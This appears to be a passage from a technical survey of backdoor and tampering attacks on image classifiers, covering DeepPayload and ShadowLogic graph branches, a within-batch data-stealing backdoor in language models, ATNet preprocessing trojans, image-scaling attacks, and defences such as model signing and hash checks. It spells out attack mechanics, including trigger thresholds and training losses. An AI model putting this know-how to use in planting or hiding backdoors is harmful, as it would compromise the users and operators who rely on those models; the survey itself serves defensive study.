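$$c = \text{sign}(\max(0, x)), \qquad y = c\,o^t + (1 - c)\,f(i)$$

The value $c$ is 1 when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, which makes it the same kind of switch as $h$ in the TrojanNet paper's simplified formula.

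Li and colleagues illustrate this with a model that returns two scores, one for cat and one for dog. The attacker wants "dog" to score 0.99 whenever a red alert icon is in the picture, so $o^t$ is (0.01, 0.99). Suppose the original model gives a photograph of a cat the scores (0.90, 0.10). Without the icon, $c$ is 0 and the user gets those scores. If somebody holds the icon next to the cat, the original model still computes its scores, but $c$ is 1 and the user gets (0.01, 0.99).

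The paper's text sets the threshold at a probability of 0.5, but its printed code switches at 0. If $x$ were the detector's probability, it would almost always be above 0, and the code would return "dog" for almost every picture. The text and code agree if $x$ is the detector's logit, because a logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5.

On a clean picture, the selector returns the original scores unchanged, whereas TrojanNet's published merge layer distorts them. Comparing the model's scores with a trusted copy's would therefore expose DeepPayload only on pictures that trigger the detector.

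### Which dimensions the attacker still needs

The resize operation lets the attacker train one detector and insert it into models with different input sizes, whereas TrojanNet's mask has to match each model. The main benefit is that a program can process many apps without adapting the detector to each one.

The attacker cannot take this shortcut with the output. The app can use the attacker's answer only if it has the right number of entries, which is two for the cat-or-dog model and 1,000 for a typical ImageNet classifier. The attacker must also know which position means "dog". Some frameworks fetch the result by the name of the output node, so DeepPayload gives the selector's output the name of the original node.

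Face recognition models usually return an embedding, a list of numbers that describes a face, and the app compares it with the stored embedding of the phone's owner. To get an $o^t$ in this format, the attacker can run the extracted model on a photograph of the owner. Anyone who shows the trigger then passes as the owner.

In ShadowLogic, a later attack by the AI security company HiddenLayer, the added operations also receive the same picture as the classifier but produce a different kind of output. They return only true or false, while the classifier, a ResNet, returns 1,000 scores. HiddenLayer therefore had to convert the true-or-false result into a large addition to the score of one chosen class, a fish called a tench.

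ShadowLogic also shows why the value range matters. Its trigger is a pure red pixel, which the added operations recognise by a red value above 2.15, a green value below −2.0 and a blue value below −1.79. These odd thresholds come from the preprocessing, which subtracts an average from each colour and divides by a typical deviation. Pure red becomes

$$\frac{1 - 0.485}{0.229} \approx 2.25, \qquad \frac{0 - 0.456}{0.224} \approx -2.04, \qquad \frac{0 - 0.406}{0.225} \approx -1.80$$

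The trigger would never work in a model that takes values from 0 to 255, because no pixel would be negative. A resize operation corrects the dimensions of a picture but not the range of its pixel values, so a DeepPayload attacker also has to find out how the app prepares those values.

### How reliably the trigger worked

Li and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of three triggers: a red alert icon on a phone screen, a handwritten letter T and a face mask. They used only five photographs of each object. They pasted these into 13,394 ImageNet pictures at random sizes, angles and brightness levels, and pasted unrelated images into other copies so that the detector would not react to just any pasted image. Training took about an hour per trigger.

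For the test, 30 volunteers each took 12 photographs: four indoors, four outdoors and four portraits. Each set of four had one normal picture and one with each trigger. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, recall is the share of trigger pictures that the detector recognised, and accuracy is the share of all pictures that it judged correctly.

| Trigger | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
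|---|---|---|---|
| Alert icon on a phone | 97.4% | 89.3% | 93.5% |
| Handwritten T | 98.0% | 58.1% | 78.5% |
| Face mask | 85.7% | 73.2% | 81.0% |

An attacker who holds up the icon should expect to trigger the backdoor 89.3% of the time. The paper's abstract gives this rate as 93.5%, but that is the detector's accuracy, which also counts normal pictures it correctly ignored. The published percentages fit a test with 84 icon pictures and 86 normal ones, in which the detector found the icon 75 times and raised two false alarms. With a test this small, a few different results would change the percentages by several points.

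The handwritten T failed as a trigger in more than two cases out of five, but this matters less if the attacker can try again with better light or a larger letter. If the trigger is a face mask, the many people who wear one for ordinary reasons would set off the backdoor by accident.

Precision was also higher in this test than it would be in practice, because half of the pictures contained a trigger. In a working app almost none would, and most activations would be false alarms. The researchers measured the effect of false alarms on accuracy by inserting the icon backdoor into five well-known classifiers and running 2,000 ImageNet pictures through each. Accuracy fell by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points, so 1.3% to 2.0% of previously correct answers became wrong. An owner might not notice the drop, but all the new errors have the same label and scores, and a tester who sorted the mistakes by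 label could spot the pattern.

The bypass added 0.2 to 1.3 milliseconds to models that took 29 to 192 milliseconds per picture, an increase of at most 3.1%. Li and colleagues ran their experiments on a server, so the delay on a phone could be longer.

### The trial on 116 Android apps

To find out how many real apps were exposed, the researchers collected 43,507 apps from Google Play and found 116 that contained a TensorFlow or TensorFlow Lite model. A program unpacked each of these apps, inserted the backdoor into its model and repacked the app. This worked for 54 of the 116 apps (46.6%), including a payment app with more than 100 million downloads.

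"Worked" means that the altered app ran without crashing. This shows that the altered model loaded and fitted the app's interface, but not that the trigger fooled all 54 apps. Li and colleagues describe the misbehaviour for three apps. One read a stop sign with a sticker as "no stopping", another accepted a stranger's face, and a third, for blind users, announced a 20-euro note as 500 Hungarian forints. The researchers also submitted the altered apps to VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus engines, and no engine reported a problem.

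The 62 failures had four causes:

| Cause | Apps | Does it protect the app? |
|---|---|---|
| The app detected that somebody had repackaged it | 34 | Yes, against this way of delivering the model |
| DeepPayload could not decode the model | 18 | Partly, if the developer used a custom format |
| The model did not take three-channel pictures | 8 | No, the prototype handled only such pictures |
| The model took integers, not floating-point numbers | 2 | No, the attacker can build a matching bypass |

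An attacker who fixed the last two gaps could reach up to 64 apps, and one who could also decode the remaining 18 models could reach 82, or 71% of the total. Some of those 18 might use a custom format that is hard to decode, while others may use a framework version that the prototype did not support. Only the 34 apps with anti-repackaging checks had a defence that Li and colleagues considered valid.

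Such a check typically compares the signature on the app's package with the developer's and stops the app if they differ. It may not cover a model that arrives separately. Some apps download their model after installation, so an attacker who controls the connection could replace it in transit. Others keep it in shared storage, where another app could overwrite it.

The 54 successes also did not include getting the altered app onto a victim's phone. Android accepts an update only if it is signed with the same key as the installed version, so the attacker would have to persuade people to install a fresh copy from somewhere else. Changing the app on one's own phone is easy but usually pointless, unless a remote service trusts the result, such as a bank that accepts a face check done on the customer's phone. Huang and colleagues likewise distinguish between getting access to a mobile model and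 being able to exploit it in somebody else's app, for attacks on mobile models generally.

### Protection for models on phones

Models inside apps are still easy to obtain. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) cites a study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites an earlier finding that 41% of machine-learning apps did not protect their models and that researchers could still extract 66% of the protected ones. Together, these figures mean that researchers could obtain models from about 80% of the apps.

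Altering the models seems no harder. *THEMIS* (2025) presents a tool that lets owners mark their models by changing some of the weights, so that they can later recognise stolen copies. Huang and colleagues report that it succeeded on 327 of 403 apps from Google Play, and that the failures came from anti-repackaging checks and unfamiliar decryption methods. The figure is not directly comparable with DeepPayload's 54 of 116, because DeepPayload adds a branch to the model rather than changing its weights. Still, it is no evidence that developers have made their models harder to alter since 2021.

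Most of the defences that Huang and colleagues survey aim to prevent theft. Some scramble a model's structure and weights, and others run part of the network inside protected hardware. These measures may do little against DeepPayload, which treats everything between the input and the output as a closed box. They help if they stop the attacker from decoding or replacing the model file, as encrypting the whole model might. Li and colleagues suggest adding useless connections to make the input and output nodes hard to identify. But the app has to feed in a picture and read the answer, so an attacker could find both nodes by watching the app run.

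Huang and colleagues list only one defence against backdoors, a tool called MMGuard, which ties the model to its app in two ways. When the app starts, it computes a hash of the model, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and stops if the hash is wrong. The model's weights also unpack correctly only with a key derived from the app's signature, so an attacker who deletes the hash check and repackages the app gets a model that gives useless answers.

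MMGuard protected 37 of 43 apps automatically and added 449 milliseconds to start-up on average. But the phone has to generate the key and do the checking, so somebody who controls the phone can watch both steps and may be able to recover the key or imitate it.

### Later backdoors in model graphs

DeepPayload's trigger has to be in the picture, but an attacker can also use the model's own output as the trigger. In one of HiddenLayer's examples, the added operations change the classifier's output from "German shepherd" to "Pomeranian", so nobody has to alter the photograph. In another, an object detector stops reporting a person whenever it also detects a cup.

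In *Persistent Backdoors*, written for HiddenLayer, Ring and Divyanshu (2025) tested how well an added branch survives fine-tuning. They used a small model that detects whether a picture contains a person, and asked ChatGPT to add a branch that makes the model output "no person" when there is a red square in the corner. For comparison, they trained the same behaviour into the weights of another copy. They then fine-tuned both copies on clean pictures, as a company might do after downloading a model.

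| Model | Correct on clean pictures | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no backdoor | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| Added branch | 76.8% | 100% |
| Added branch, after clean fine-tuning | 77.4% | 100% |
| Backdoor in the weights | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Backdoor in the weights, after clean fine-tuning | 77.3% | 35.7% |

Ring and Divyanshu write that fine-tuning more than halved the success of the backdoor in the weights. The first row suggests that fine-tuning removed it completely, because even the untouched model scores 36.2% on the same measure. The added branch also kept working after they converted the model to ONNX and to NVIDIA's TensorRT format. The test used a single small model, and HiddenLayer sells a scanner for such backdoors. Childress and colleagues write that ShadowLogic persists even through full retraining on ImageNet, a much harder test.

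The red-square branch survives fine-tuning because it compares pixels with fixed values and has no weights to change. DeepPayload's detector does have weights, but the selector's formula suggests that ordinary fine-tuning would leave them unchanged. Training adjusts a weight according to how much a small change in it would alter the error. The switch $c$ is exactly 0 or 1, and almost any small change in the detector's weights would leave it at the same value, so training would not adjust them. As with TrojanNet, replacing the model's final layers for a new task could still disable the attack.

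An altered graph can also harm users whose own requests contain no trigger. Servers often process several users' requests in one batch to save time. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, added operations that copy data from one position in the batch to another. An attacker who put a trigger in their own request could then read or replace another user's answer. The researchers demonstrated this on language models but write that the method also applies to vision models.

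Their defence is a program that follows each user's data through the graph and tries to prove that no answer depends on anyone else's input. It examined 1,680 ONNX files from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. It proved 361 safe, found leaks between users in 269, and reached neither verdict on the other 1,050. All the leaks came from a compression step that processes the whole batch together, not from deliberate tampering. A proof holds only for the input dimensions that the program checked, because a backdoor could become active only at one particular input size. A proof would also not rule out DeepPayload, because its bypass handles each picture separately.

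### What a model signature proves

Li and colleagues recommend that apps check a model's signature before using it. Since then, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a standard way to sign models, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list with a private key. The user's software computes the hashes again and checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone has inserted a DeepPayload branch after the model was signed, the hash of the model file no longer matches. The check also detects changes to the weights, which Palo Alto Networks' rule for suspicious graph branches is not designed to find.

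The publisher can also sign without managing a long-term key. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, its service confirms the signer's identity, issues a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model, and records the signing in a public log. A company that watches the log can notice if an employee signs a model in its name without permission.

Adoption of model signing is still partial. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Kaggle, a platform for sharing data and models, has worked with OpenSSF on signing models at upload, which OpenSSF calls an experiment. Google (2025) hoped that machine-learning frameworks would eventually sign and verify models without extra work by developers. In OpenSSF's July podcast *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who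 leads the group's AI work, still described automatic checks in PyTorch and JAX as something that might come.

A valid signature proves that the files have not changed since a particular person or organisation signed them, but not that they were harmless when signed. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged their colleagues' training by tampering with a saved copy of a model, from which training then continued. If the company had signed the finished model, the signature would have been valid despite the sabotage. A signature would also be valid if a compromised conversion tool added a branch to the model just before signing.

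The signer's identity matters as much as the hash. An attacker can download a model, insert a bypass and sign the result with their own key, and the signature will be valid. Users are protected only if they check that the signer is the publisher they expected. Maruseac says that several accounts on Hugging Face have offered versions of Meta's Llama models, and that security researchers uploaded some of them to show that a familiar name doesn't prove where a model came from.

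He argues that signatures are necessary because nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it is malicious, and that users find out only when they run it. The first claim does not hold for added branches, and running a model reveals a backdoor only if someone happens to supply the trigger.

For phone apps, the signature must also remain valid after the model is converted. A developer may download a signed PyTorch model and convert it to a TensorFlow Lite file, which has a different hash, so the original signature can't verify the file in the app. Küchler and colleagues consider redistribution by third parties, who convert or adapt models and upload them again, the main risk for graph backdoors. OpenSSF plans to address this in version 2 of its format by letting a signer state that one model is a compressed version of another. Users would still have to trust the signer, or repeat the conversion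 themselves and compare the results.

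## Amplification Trojan Network: a module placed in front of the target model

The Amplification Trojan Network (ATNet) is a small network that Hu and colleagues put into the software that prepares pictures for the target model. It rewrites every picture before the model receives it. ATNet barely alters ordinary pictures, but if the attacker has made tiny changes to a picture, it enlarges them enough that the model misclassifies the picture. ATNet doesn't change the model file, so a defender can't detect it by comparing the file with a trusted copy, which would reveal the extra branch added by TrojanNet or DeepPayload.

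The attacker needs write access to some step before the model. The model itself can stay sealed in its package.

### Why the module fits any model with the same input shape

Write $F$ for the target model and $G$ for the module. If $F$ takes arrays with $h$ rows, $w$ columns and $c$ colour channels, then $G$ must take an array of that shape and return another of the same shape:

$$G:\mathbb{R}^{h\times w\times c}\to\mathbb{R}^{h\times w\times c}, \qquad F:\mathbb{R}^{h\times w\times c}\to\mathbb{R}^{m}$$

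The system then computes $F(G(x))$ instead of $F(x)$, and $F$ runs without an error because it still receives an array of the right shape. The number of classes $m$ does not restrict $G$, so an attacker can connect the module without knowing $m$, whereas connecting TrojanNet's merge layer requires it. The data type and value range must still match, as in the earlier attacks.

ATNet is a U-Net, a network that shrinks a picture in stages and then enlarges it again, copying detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. Hu and colleagues adapted it from a defence by Liao and co-workers, who placed a denoiser in front of a classifier to remove adversarial noise. Developers also put such networks in front of classifiers for legitimate reasons, so finding one there doesn't prove an attack.

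### What the module has to achieve

The attack has three main requirements for a clean picture $x_c$ with the correct label $l$, a small change $\delta$ and a wrong label $l^*$ that the attacker chooses.

$$\arg\max F(G(x_c)) = l$$

A clean picture keeps its correct label after passing through the module. (The expression $\arg\max$ picks the class with the highest output.)

$$\arg\max F(G(x_c+\delta)) = l^*$$

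The same picture with the attacker's change added gets the attacker's label.

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Each number in the array changes by at most $\epsilon$. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so a bound of 0.004 is about one of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary image file, and 0.01 is about two and a half, both too small to see.

Hu and colleagues add that the target model on its own should still classify $x_c+\delta$ correctly. The perturbation therefore works only on a system that somebody has tampered with, which makes it closer to a trigger than to an adversarial example. But an ATNet attacker has to compute a new $\delta$ for each picture and target label, whereas TrojanNet's trigger is a fixed pattern that works on any picture.

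Hu and colleagues mainly compute it with the Basic Iterative Method, a standard method for making adversarial examples. The method uses gradients to find which way to change each pixel to make $l^*$ more likely. It changes every pixel by a small step in that direction, trims any change that exceeds $\epsilon$, and repeats the process, ten times in most of their experiments.

### How training balances two losses

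The module learns by minimising a sum of two losses:

$$\min_G \; c_i L_i + L_b$$

$$L_i = \|F(G(x_c)) - F(x_c)\|_2^2, \qquad L_b = \text{CE}\big(F(G(x_c+\delta)),\, l^*\big)$$

In these formulas $F$ returns logits. The identity loss $L_i$ is the squared difference between the logits for a clean picture with and without the module. The attack loss $L_b$ is the cross-entropy, which equals minus the natural logarithm of the softmax score for the attacker's label $l^*$, so it is large when that score is low. The weight $c_i$ sets how much importance the attacker gives to preserving the logits for clean pictures.

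The toy model from the first section gave a photograph of a cat logits of 3, 1 and 0 for cat, fox and dog, and a score of 0.042 for "dog". Suppose the attacker wants the model to output "dog". A module that changes nothing has an identity loss of 0 and, if the perturbation has no effect by itself, an attack loss of $-\ln 0.042 \approx 3.17$. Suppose another module raises the score for "dog" to 0.90 on the perturbed picture but shifts the clean logits to 2.8, 1.1 and 0.1. Its attack loss is 0.11 and its identity loss is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06. With $c_i = 150$, the value that Hu and colleagues used for targeted attacks on their two smaller datasets, its total loss is 9.1. This is higher than the 3.17 for the module that changes nothing, so training would favor a module that disturbs clean pictures less.

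The perturbation and the module depend on each other, so training alternates between them. In each round, the program takes a labelled picture, picks a wrong label, computes $\delta$ for the current module, and adjusts the module's weights. Because the wrong label varies between rounds, one module can work for every target class, and the attacker can choose the label later, when preparing a picture. The target model's weights stay fixed throughout.

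### Results at very small perturbations

The table gives results for modules trained on ten-step targeted perturbations. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10 of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Two of the target models had undergone adversarial training, which means training a classifier on perturbed pictures so that it learns to resist them. Targeted success is the share of perturbed pictures to which the target model assigned the attacker's chosen label.

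| Target model and dataset | Bound $\epsilon$ | Clean accuracy without module | Clean accuracy with module | Targeted success without module | Targeted success with module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 0.05 | 99.49% | 99.02% | 1.23% | 42.57% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR10 | 0.004 | 95.00% | 94.28% | 17.94% | 86.52% |
| ResNet18 with adversarial training, CIFAR10 | 0.004 | 90.69% | 89.71% | 1.94% | 83.19% |
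| ResNet50 with adversarial training, ImageNet | 0.01 | 59.06% | 58.96% | 0.36% | 93.16% |

The figures without the module come from perturbations computed for the target model alone, so the baseline attack was also as strong as the method allows. On MNIST, a module trained on simpler one-step perturbations did much better, with 84.99% success.

The module causes the errors. When Hu and colleagues gave ResNet18 the perturbed pictures directly, its accuracy was 95.12%, about the same as on clean ones. Their sample images are consistent with this, since the module's output looks clean for a clean picture and noisy for a perturbed one.

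Against an ordinary classifier, though, the module is less necessary than it appears from the table. Hu and colleagues also tried the C&W attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works and has no fixed bound. Without any module, it fooled the plain ResNet18 on every picture. The mean size of its perturbations (the square root of the summed squared changes) was 0.184, compared with 0.0497 with one of the modules in place. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR10 picture, 0.184 is a change of only 0.0033 per number, less than one step in an image file. An attacker who has the model's gradients can therefore already fool an undefended ResNet18 with changes that nobody would see. ATNet helps more against models with adversarial training, and Hu and colleagues chose one for the ImageNet test because standard attacks broke the ordinary ResNet50 too easily.

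Training takes few pictures. For ImageNet, the researchers used five from each of the 1,000 classes. In another test, they trained on 750 classes and attacked pictures from the remaining 250, and the success rate of targeted attacks was still 91.68%. An attacker would therefore not need pictures of every class the target model recognises.

Getting the perturbation to the module intact is a harder problem. The experiments used digital arrays, and changes of one or two steps per pixel could easily disappear when software compresses or resizes a picture. In the monitoring-camera example from the first section, a person in front of the lens cannot control pixels that precisely. The attacker would have to insert the perturbed picture after the sensor, and someone who can do that could often insert a different picture instead and would not need the module.

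### Connecting the module and training it

The published interface is enough to connect ATNet but not to train it. Both losses contain $F$, so the computer has to know how a change in the module's output would change the target model's answer. By the chain rule, the gradient for the module's weights $\theta$ has two factors:

$$\frac{\partial F(G_\theta(x))}{\partial \theta} = \left.\frac{\partial F(z)}{\partial z}\right|_{z=G_\theta(x)} \cdot \frac{\partial G_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta}$$

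The attacker can compute the second factor because it involves only the module. The first factor is the target model's gradient, and computing it exactly requires the model's weights, which interface descriptions do not contain.

Defenders have run into the same problem. In *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?* (2022), Zhang, Yao and colleagues wanted to train a denoiser in front of a classifier whose owner would not share its weights. They estimated the missing factor by changing the classifier's input slightly in many directions and recording how the output changed. On CIFAR10, a denoiser trained with true gradients gave a standard accuracy of 71.80%, compared with 44.81% for one trained with estimates from 192 random directions. The estimates were poor because the input has 3,072 numbers, and 192 directions cover only a small part of that space. They then added an autoencoder, a network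 that compresses the picture to 192 numbers and rebuilds it, so that 192 queries could cover every direction. Accuracy rose to 72.23%. *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser* (2023) proposes a similar defence that uses a U-Net, the same type of network as ATNet, and also relies only on the model's responses to queries.

So it is possible to train a useful module in front of a closed model, and an attacker might be able to do it too, but it would take many queries. At 192 queries per picture, one pass through CIFAR10's 50,000 training pictures takes 9.6 million queries, and Zhang and colleagues trained for hundreds of passes. The method also needs the model's scores, not just its labels, because a label rarely changes when the input changes slightly. Nobody seems to have trained an amplifying module this way.

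### Transfer to other classifiers

A cheaper option is to train the module on a substitute model and hope that it works on the real target. Hu and colleagues took their modules for ResNet18 and placed them in front of three other CIFAR10 classifiers, again with a bound of 0.004. These are the results for the module trained on ten-step targeted perturbations:

| New target model | Clean accuracy without module | Clean accuracy with module | Targeted success without module | Targeted success with module |
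|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-small | 91.02% | 90.06% | 32.32% | 97.07% |
| AlexNet | 90.56% | 89.98% | 5.58% | 54.99% |
| VGG9 | 92.43% | 91.70% | 9.50% | 84.23% |

The attack succeeded least often on AlexNet, although a module trained on one-step perturbations raised the success rate there to 65.19%. Hu and colleagues conclude that different networks may share some weaknesses.

This result may not help an attacker who knows only the interface. The researchers don't state whose gradients they used in the transfer test, but their formulas define $\delta$ through $F(G(x))$, where $F$ is the model under attack, so they probably recomputed every perturbation with the new target's gradients. If so, the module transferred, but the test didn't measure whether the perturbations would. An attacker without the new model's weights could install the module but might still be unable to make pictures that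 exploit it.

Such an attacker could compute the perturbations on the substitute, or search for them with queries and no gradients. The module might help a query search, since smaller changes suffice, but it might also hinder one, because Hu and colleagues found that it makes the loss change much more erratically around each picture. With ten steps, their attack became less successful as they allowed larger perturbations, and they needed fifty steps to correct this. They tested neither method for an attacker without gradients. All four classifiers had also trained on the same CIFAR10 pictures, so an attacker whose substitute learned from different data has less reason to expect success.

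The missing gradients are less of an obstacle on phones, because an attacker can often copy the model out of the app and compute the gradients directly.

### Tampering with preprocessing code

No independent replication or direct follow-up of ATNet appears to have been published by October 2026. Related work shows that preprocessing code can be tampered with. In *Beyond the Model*, Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023) altered this code in Android apps without changing the models. Of 517 apps with TensorFlow Lite models, 320 used ML Kit, Google's toolkit for tasks such as face detection. The researchers changed the height, width and rotation that an app passes to ML Kit with a picture, and managed to insert the new code into 261 of the 320 apps (81.56%).

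Sang and colleagues describe these apps as successfully attacked, but the percentage measures how often they managed to insert code. They show the effect for two apps, in which face detection and selfie segmentation stopped working. Making a model fail is much easier than making it return a chosen label, so the study supports only the first part of Hu and colleagues' scenario, that an attacker can get code into the step before the model. Sang and colleagues expect victims to get the altered app from third-party app stores.

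Other recent papers describe attacks at different points around an unchanged model. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) study malicious extensions to the runtime, the software that executes a model. Developers install such extensions to speed up models on particular hardware, and an extension can read and change some of the arrays that pass through it. In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa (2026) also transform inputs before they reach an unchanged classifier, but they do this in the attacker's own software, so they need no write access.

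### Checking the code and the array

Defences that examine only the target model cannot find ATNet. The model's hash and signature remain valid, its graph has no extra branch, and it contains no backdoor for a trigger search to find. Adversarial training doesn't solve the problem either, as the ImageNet result shows.

Integrity checks therefore have to cover everything that handles the picture before it reaches the model, including decoders, resizing libraries, runtime extensions and, for a camera, the image processor's firmware. MMGuard's hash check, described in the previous section, would miss altered preprocessing code, but MMGuard also uses the app's signature, which should still stop a repackaged app.

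A signature on the code has the same limit as one on a model. As Rahaman and colleagues point out, it doesn't cover what a package does to the arrays once it runs. Somebody has to review the code before trusting it, but in a survey by Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), only 21.8% of machine-learning practitioners and 44.6% of machine-learning researchers said they would manually inspect the source code of a third-party model. A reviewer has a fair chance of spotting ATNet, because ordinary resizing and rescaling need no trained weights. A neural network in the preprocessing step should at least have a documented purpose.

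Defenders can also run the original picture through a trusted copy of the preprocessing software and compare the result with the array that reaches the model. This works better than comparing the model's answers, because the identity loss trains the module to preserve the logits on clean pictures but does not directly limit how much the pixels change. A U-Net that rebuilds a picture is unlikely to reproduce every pixel value exactly. Since Hu and colleagues also gave ATNet an on/off switch, the comparison should run on samples throughout normal operation, not just during an inspection.

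Two trojan-free versions of the same preprocessing can differ slightly, for instance in rounding, so the defender has to tolerate small differences. An attacker could exploit this by adding a penalty for changed pixels to the training loss, but on a perturbed picture the module still has to change the pixels enough to change the label. The ResNet50 with adversarial training almost never gave the attacker's label when the baseline attack could change each number by at most 0.01, so the module presumably has to make larger changes than that. Much smaller changes can fool an ordinary ResNet18, and these could be too small to distinguish from rounding differences. The comparison should therefore work best on models that already have adversarial training, though nobody seems to have tested it against ATNet.

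The defender also has to read the array at the last point before the target model. Hu and colleagues note that an attacker can package the module with the model, and a check at the package's input port would then cover only the picture as it was before the module changed it.

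## Image-scaling attacks: using the model's fixed input size

An image-scaling attack hides one picture inside another, and the hidden picture appears only when software shrinks the image to the target model's input size. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) made an image that looked like a sheep to people, but Baidu's image service labelled it "Grey Wolf" with a score of 0.94.

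The attacker needs query access and must know how the service shrinks images. This attack works with ordinary, unmodified resizing code, whereas ATNet's attacker must install a malicious module in the preprocessing software. The model receives a picture of a wolf and labels it correctly, so training it to resist adversarial examples doesn't help.

### How shrinking can change a picture

Most image classifiers accept only one input size, so software has to resize the photographs that users upload. Resizing is needed even when the pictures always come from the same camera. Xiao and colleagues note that NVIDIA's sample models for self-driving cars took 200 by 66 pixels, while the cameras NVIDIA recommended produced images from 320 by 240 to 1928 by 1208. A developer who doesn't want to retrain the model has to shrink the frames. Machine-learning frameworks often do this automatically, so the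 developer may never have chosen a scaling method.

The simplest method is nearest-neighbour scaling, which copies one source pixel for each output pixel and ignores the rest. If a service shrinks a picture from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224, each output pixel corresponds to a block of 4 by 4 source pixels, and the software copies one of those 16. It therefore reads 50,176 of the 802,816 pixels, or 6.25%, and these alone determine the model's input.

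An attacker can take a photograph of a sheep, overwrite those 50,176 pixels with a small photograph of a wolf, and leave the other 93.75% unchanged. If one block of the sheep picture has a brightness of 200 throughout (on a scale from 0 for black to 255 for white) and the corresponding wolf pixel is 40, the attacker changes one pixel in the block from 200 to 40. The model receives the 40, but the block's average brightness falls only from 200 to 190, so a person looking at the whole picture still sees a sheep, perhaps with a faint grid of dots.

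The dots are harder to hide when the two pictures differ greatly in brightness. Xiao and colleagues give the extreme case of a black picture hidden inside a white one, where people would notice the dark dots.

### Finding the smallest change

Other scaling methods blend several source pixels into each output pixel, so the attacker can't simply overwrite a grid. The attacker has to solve an optimisation problem instead. Let $S$ be the source image that people should see, $T$ the small target image that the model should receive, and $\Delta$ the change to the source:

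$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|\Delta\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\text{scale}(S+\Delta)-T\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad 0 \le S+\Delta \le 255$$

The first expression minimizes the sum of the squared pixel changes. The constraint with $\epsilon$ requires every pixel of the shrunken image to be close to the target. Xiao and colleagues allowed a difference of up to 1% of the maximum brightness.

This problem doesn't involve the target model, so the attacker needs neither its weights nor its gradients. The same image works against any model whose input goes through the same scaling step.

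A computer can solve the problem efficiently because common scaling methods are linear. Every output pixel is a weighted sum of source pixels, and the libraries scale first in one direction and then in the other, so the whole operation is a matrix multiplication:

$$\text{scale}(A) = L\,A\,R$$

The matrices $L$ and $R$ contain the weights for the two directions. When Pillow, a Python imaging library, shrinks a column of four pixels to two with its bilinear method, the first output pixel is the sum of 3/7 of the first source pixel, 3/7 of the second and 1/7 of the third. An attacker who can run the library can measure these weights without reading its code. If the attacker scales an image that is white along the diagonal and black elsewhere, the output's brightness values are the weights, apart from rounding.

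The problem has linear constraints and a squared objective, so it is a convex quadratic program, and standard solvers can find the best solution. Xiao and colleagues sped up the computation by handling one direction at a time and solving each row or column separately, which slightly reduces precision.

### Why the scaling ratio and the filter width matter

A solution always has to produce the target image, but it may change the source so much that people notice. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, explain when this happens. The scaling ratio $\beta$ is the source width divided by the output width. The filter width $\sigma$ is the width of the window of source pixels that the algorithm blends for each output pixel. If both are the same horizontally and vertically, the share $r$ of source pixels that affect the output is at most

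$$r \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}$$

and never more than 100%. In the versions that Quiring and colleagues examined, OpenCV and TensorFlow used fixed widths of 1 for nearest-neighbour, 2 for bilinear and 4 for bicubic scaling. The formula then gives these upper limits:

| Scaling method | Filter width | Ratio 4 (896 to 224) | Ratio 8 (1,792 to 224) | Ratio 16 (3,584 to 224) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
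| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 6.25% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Bilinear | 2 | 25% | 6.25% | 1.6% |
| Bicubic | 4 | 100% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Area | same as the ratio | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The attacker controls the scaling ratio by choosing how large an image to upload, so widening a fixed-width filter only forces the attacker to upload a larger image. Area scaling averages all the pixels that map to each output pixel, so its window grows with the image and a larger image doesn't help the attacker.

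In signal processing, this problem is called aliasing. Recording a pattern correctly requires at least two samples per cycle of its finest detail. With fewer, two very different patterns can produce the same samples. Smoothing before sampling is meant to remove detail that is too fine, but a window two pixels wide smooths far too little when the samples are eight pixels apart.

Quiring and colleagues tested the theory on 600 ImageNet photographs at ratios from 2 to 10, using the classifier VGG19. All the attack images received the target's class after shrinking with every scaling method they tried except Pillow's bilinear method, for which 87% did. They also asked 36 people what they saw in a sample of the images. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, the participants missed most of the hidden pictures once the ratio exceeded 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, they noticed the hidden picture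 every time, because Pillow widens those filters as the ratio grows.

An app's exposure could therefore depend on a library its developer never thought about. PyTorch used Pillow's bilinear method by default, while TensorFlow's default was a bilinear filter with a fixed width of 2. These findings are for Pillow 6.0, OpenCV 4.1 and TensorFlow 1.14, and later versions may behave differently.

### Testing whether a hidden input size protects a service

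Xiao and colleagues first attacked classifiers on their own computers, where they knew the input size and scaling method. They built a demonstration program around a GoogleNet model for each of Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, and the attack worked with each framework's default scaling method. They had no working attack for area or Lanczos scaling but warned against considering these methods safe. Quiring and colleagues found Lanczos comparable to bicubic scaling, so the warning was justified for Lanczos.

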